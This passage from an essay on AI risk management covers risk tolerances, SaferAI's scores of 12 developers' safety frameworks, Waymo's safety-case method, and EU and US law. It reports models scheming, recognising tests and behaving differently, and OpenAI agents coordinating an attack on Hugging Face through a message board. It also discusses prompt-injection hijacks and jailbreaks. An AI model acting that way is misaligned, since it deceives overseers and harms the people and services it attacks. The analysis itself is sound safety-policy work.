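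Monitoring lowers the risk only if someone can act in time. OpenAI's monitor for Astra, for instance, may intervene too late. Waymo can respond more strongly, by suspending part or all of its service if it finds a problem on the road. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, explain this in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*.

OpenAI and Apollo Research used a new training method to cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% of cases to under 1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats this as a real reduction in risk and the remainder as residual risk that the developer accepts. The drop is large, but the percentages don't measure how much people use the model or how much harm the remaining cases do.

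American regulators, for example, limit the probability of a catastrophic aircraft failure to one in a billion per flight hour. An engineer can fail to meet this limit, and an outsider can check whether it has been met. Of the four responses, only meeting a stated limit can show that a risk is low enough, and only if the limit itself is justified.

### A limit on harm and a level of ability

AI developers' policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which require a safeguard once a system reaches a certain level of capability. These are easy to mistake for limits on risk. A capability threshold is like a law requiring better brakes on every car with more than 300 horsepower. Such a law doesn't specify how many road deaths the country is willing to accept, whereas a risk tolerance would.

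OpenAI's framework illustrates the difference. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one of its thresholds is a measurable level of ability, reached when AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time comparable progress took in 2024 and can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it doesn't specify what probability of such harm it would accept, so its risk tolerance is incomplete.

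Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk and often leave out everything outside the model. If a criminal group learns to use an existing model better, the risk rises even though the model's abilities stay the same.

A complete policy would specify what measured strength a model's safeguards must reach once the model can do a certain dangerous thing, and explain why this keeps the expected harm within the risk tolerance. No developer had done this when SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, assessed their frameworks. None had even set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, such as 1%.

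Some developers compare a new model with their previous one or with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can hide a gradual rise in total risk. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though nobody approved an increase of that size.

### What two reviews found

SaferAI's December 2025 assessment covers the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul the year before. SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two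 others checked them for consistency.

| Developer | Whole framework | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | Below 10% |

Meta did best on risk tolerance because it listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI's framework gave a figure for harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but nothing comparable for loss of control. No company combined severity with probability or described a process for choosing its tolerance, such as consulting the public.

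These scores measure documents, so a careful company may score lower than a careless one that writes more. A company may also fail to follow its framework, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. A company could even score well with a threshold too high to catch anything dangerous. SaferAI used a benchmark that its staff had helped to develop, and it had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. The Anthropic score is for the policy in force before February 2026.

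Even so, the result on risk tolerance is hard to dismiss, because anyone can check that these documents contain no probability.

The April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues covers every stage of risk management and finds similar gaps. The two reviews share an author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. One gap is that developers often leave out a safety margin. Suppose a developer allows at most 1% of jailbreaks to work, and its testers measure 0.8%. If real attackers are twice as successful as the testers, the true rate is 1.6%, which is over the limit. A developer that expects such a difference should require a test result of 0.5% or less. The margin also has to allow for the model becoming more capable after testing, for example because someone gives it better tools.

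There is also no agreed way to add up different kinds of risk. Suppose a model creates a 0.1% chance per year of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If the model also discriminates against some job applicants and misleads some voters, calculating the total loss would require putting a price on each of those harms, and people disagree about the prices. Some industries accept an increase in one risk if another falls by at least as much, but this also requires a way to compare the two.

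A developer could avoid the problem by setting a separate limit for each risk and withholding the model if it exceeds any of them. Ziosi and colleagues don't settle whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a whole system. One probably should be enough when the risk is severe, since a low risk of discrimination doesn't make up for a high risk of a cyberattack. But separate limits don't control the total risk, because a model could be just under all of them.

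### What tests can establish before release

Suppose the developer of the hotel agent sets a limit of one hijack a month. Its agents meet 100 planted pages a day, or 3,000 a month, so at most one planted text in 3,000 may work. If an agent resists n attacks without a single failure, the highest failure rate p that still fits the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

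The developer would therefore need to run about 9,000 attacks with no successes, or about 14,000 with one success. This is feasible for an automated test, so a developer can set a numerical limit for prompt injection and check whether the system meets it.

The calculation assumes that the test attacks resemble the real ones, which is harder to ensure. According to Ziosi and colleagues, testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its users will later have. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result. Most tests also examine one model by itself, so they would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents used to organise the attack on Hugging Face.

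Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which was one of Apollo Research's worries about GPT-6 Astra.

Outside testers can reduce these problems if they are independent and have enough access. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what the audit covered, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Testers who see only a model's answers tend to miss flaws they could find with access to its inner workings.

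Testing alone can't establish very low probabilities. To confirm by flying that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, 1,000 aircraft would each have to fly 3,000 hours a year for 1,000 years without such a failure. Engineers instead reason from the design. If an aircraft can land with any one of three independent systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

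AI developers also use several layers of protection, but they can't assume that the layers fail independently. Suppose a model refuses nine in ten jailbreaks and a separate filter also stops nine in ten. If the failures are independent, 1% of jailbreaks get through, but if the same ones get past both layers, 10% do. Such overlap is a real possibility when the filter is itself a language model trained on similar data.

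### How a safety case works

A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965. Waymo's safety case is a useful model because the company has explained its method in unusual detail. Its main claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes as a legal requirement for vehicles on American roads. Waymo makes the case in roughly seven steps.

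1. Define the system and its conditions. Waymo specifies the vehicle, the software, the cities, the weather and the size of the fleet.
2. List the hazards. Some come from the car's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Others come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist, or from running the service, such as a stranger getting into the car.
3. Set the criteria and targets before seeing the results. Waymo has 12 criteria. One compares predicted crashes of each severity with those of human drivers, and another covers cars that stop where they shouldn't and delay other people.
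4. Gather evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. In simulated emergencies, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. This is a harder standard than the average driver in its public crash figures.
5. Connect the evidence to the claim and try to break the argument. Safety experts who did not develop the methods write the case, and another employee checks it for bias.
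6. Decide whether and how to release. The people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can cap the fleet's mileage and introduce new software gradually.
7. Compare what happens on the road with the predictions, and restrict or stop the service if necessary.

Waymo's method has gaps too. Favarò and colleagues include no numerical targets in their account of the 12 criteria, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one figure. Waymo therefore judges the total risk qualitatively. Outsiders can't tell exactly how much risk the company accepts, although they can learn how it decides. Everyone who approves a release works for Waymo. The process also didn't prevent its cars from driving into a construction closure on a California freeway.

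The developer of a general-purpose model would have trouble with most of the steps.

| Step | Can the developer complete it? |
|---|---|
| Define the system and its conditions | Only for a narrow use, because customers add tools and find new uses |
| List the hazards | Partly; SaferAI gave almost every company 0% for its plans to find new kinds of risk |
| Set criteria and targets | Yes for failures it can count, such as hijacks, but not for the total harm |
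| Gather evidence | Partly, because test results may not predict behaviour in use |
| Connect the evidence to the claim | Only weakly for the most serious harms |
| Decide how to release | Yes, for example by limiting users, tools and access |
| Monitor and stop | Largely, if the model runs on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights |

The fifth step is the hardest for severe harms. A developer can argue that its model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Inability is the simplest to show, but OpenAI can't use this argument for cyberattacks by GPT-6 Astra, because its own tests showed that the model can carry them out. The second argument depends on layers of safeguards that may fail together. The third relies on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

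*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for some of these difficulties, including models that keep changing and tasks with no known correct answer. Templates can make it easier to see where evidence is missing, but they can't provide that evidence.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that AI researchers usually begin the safety case too late. They tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In other industries the case begins with the design. An AI developer that followed this practice would also have to justify its training data and its decision to build the model at all. This matters especially for models that cause harm inside the company before release.

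A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had already assumed it was safe, and missed the danger that destroyed it. Ziosi and colleagues worry that safety cases for AI could also create false confidence, because safety cases work best for mature technologies with well-understood hazards.

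### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring an acceptable level of risk. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards where appropriate, and inform the businesses that use the system.

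The AI Act's article on risk management sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and lets the provider make the first judgement about what is acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the European Commission's original draft unworkable. It recommended letting providers consider costs and what is reasonable, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. The final text refers to technical feasibility, which appears stricter than "as low as reasonably practicable" because a measure can be feasible but enormously expensive.

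Most providers don't have to comply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for most high-risk systems and set a deadline of August 2028 for others. The duties have not changed. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that lawmakers only delayed them.

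A business that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool can take on the provider's duties, even though such a model isn't automatically high-risk (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). That business may know much less about the model's failures than the company that trained it.

The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules, which the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the code requires risk-acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and reasons for releasing a model. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. But the code is stricter about explaining a decision than about how much risk a developer may accept, because developers set their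 own criteria and may describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical" instead of giving a probability and an amount of damage.

American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. SaferAI's researchers note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises such as "appropriate safeguards", which they can nearly always argue they kept, instead of promises they could clearly break, such as keeping successful jailbreaks below 1%.

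In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than California's that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, focuses on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

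### Who should have to prove what

Supporters of stricter rules want developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. The developer chooses to create the risk, knows most about the system and expects to profit from it. Otherwise, the public would have to prove the danger with less information, perhaps only after people had been harmed. Aircraft manufacturers already have to meet such a requirement.

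Opponents reply that the science of AI risk is too young for this. If nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, a strict rule would block every such model, including those that would do much more good than harm. Demanding numbers might also produce figures that look precise but mean little. Suppose between 1 and 10 groups a year try to build a weapon with AI, the model makes the difference in 1% to 10% of cases, and each success kills 100 to 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths then ranges from 1 to 1,000 a year. A developer that reported only "32 deaths", roughly the geometric mean of that range, would hide the fact that the expected number could be about 30 times higher or lower.

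This is a good objection to requiring a single number for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't excuse developers from setting limits on failures they already measure. OpenAI, for example, publishes how often planted instructions and jailbreaks succeed against Astra in its tests. A company that can measure these rates can also announce, before the next test, what result would make it withhold the model. Such a limit wouldn't cap total harm, but it would prevent the company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the score.

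SaferAI's scores also suggest that immature science is only part of the problem. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, which fits the claim that this part is difficult. But it would score 75% on governance, where the median company scores 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit, which companies could introduce without any advance in the science of AI.

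If nobody can estimate a catastrophic risk, the critics' case is weaker, but the developer can't claim to know that the risk is acceptable either. This doesn't prove that every release is wrong, because the benefits of release and the harms of delay are also uncertain. But if people who never agreed to the risk could be harmed, it is reasonable to expect the developer to produce stronger evidence than its critics.

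The evidence needed can depend on how much harm a failure could do. For a hotel-booking agent, a measured hijack rate, a limit with a safety margin and a small first release might be enough. Waymo gathered much of its evidence this way, capping the miles its cars could drive while it learned how they behaved. A cap works when harm grows with use, but it offers much less protection against a model that might break out of its first test. The developer of such a model would need a convincing safety argument before running that test.
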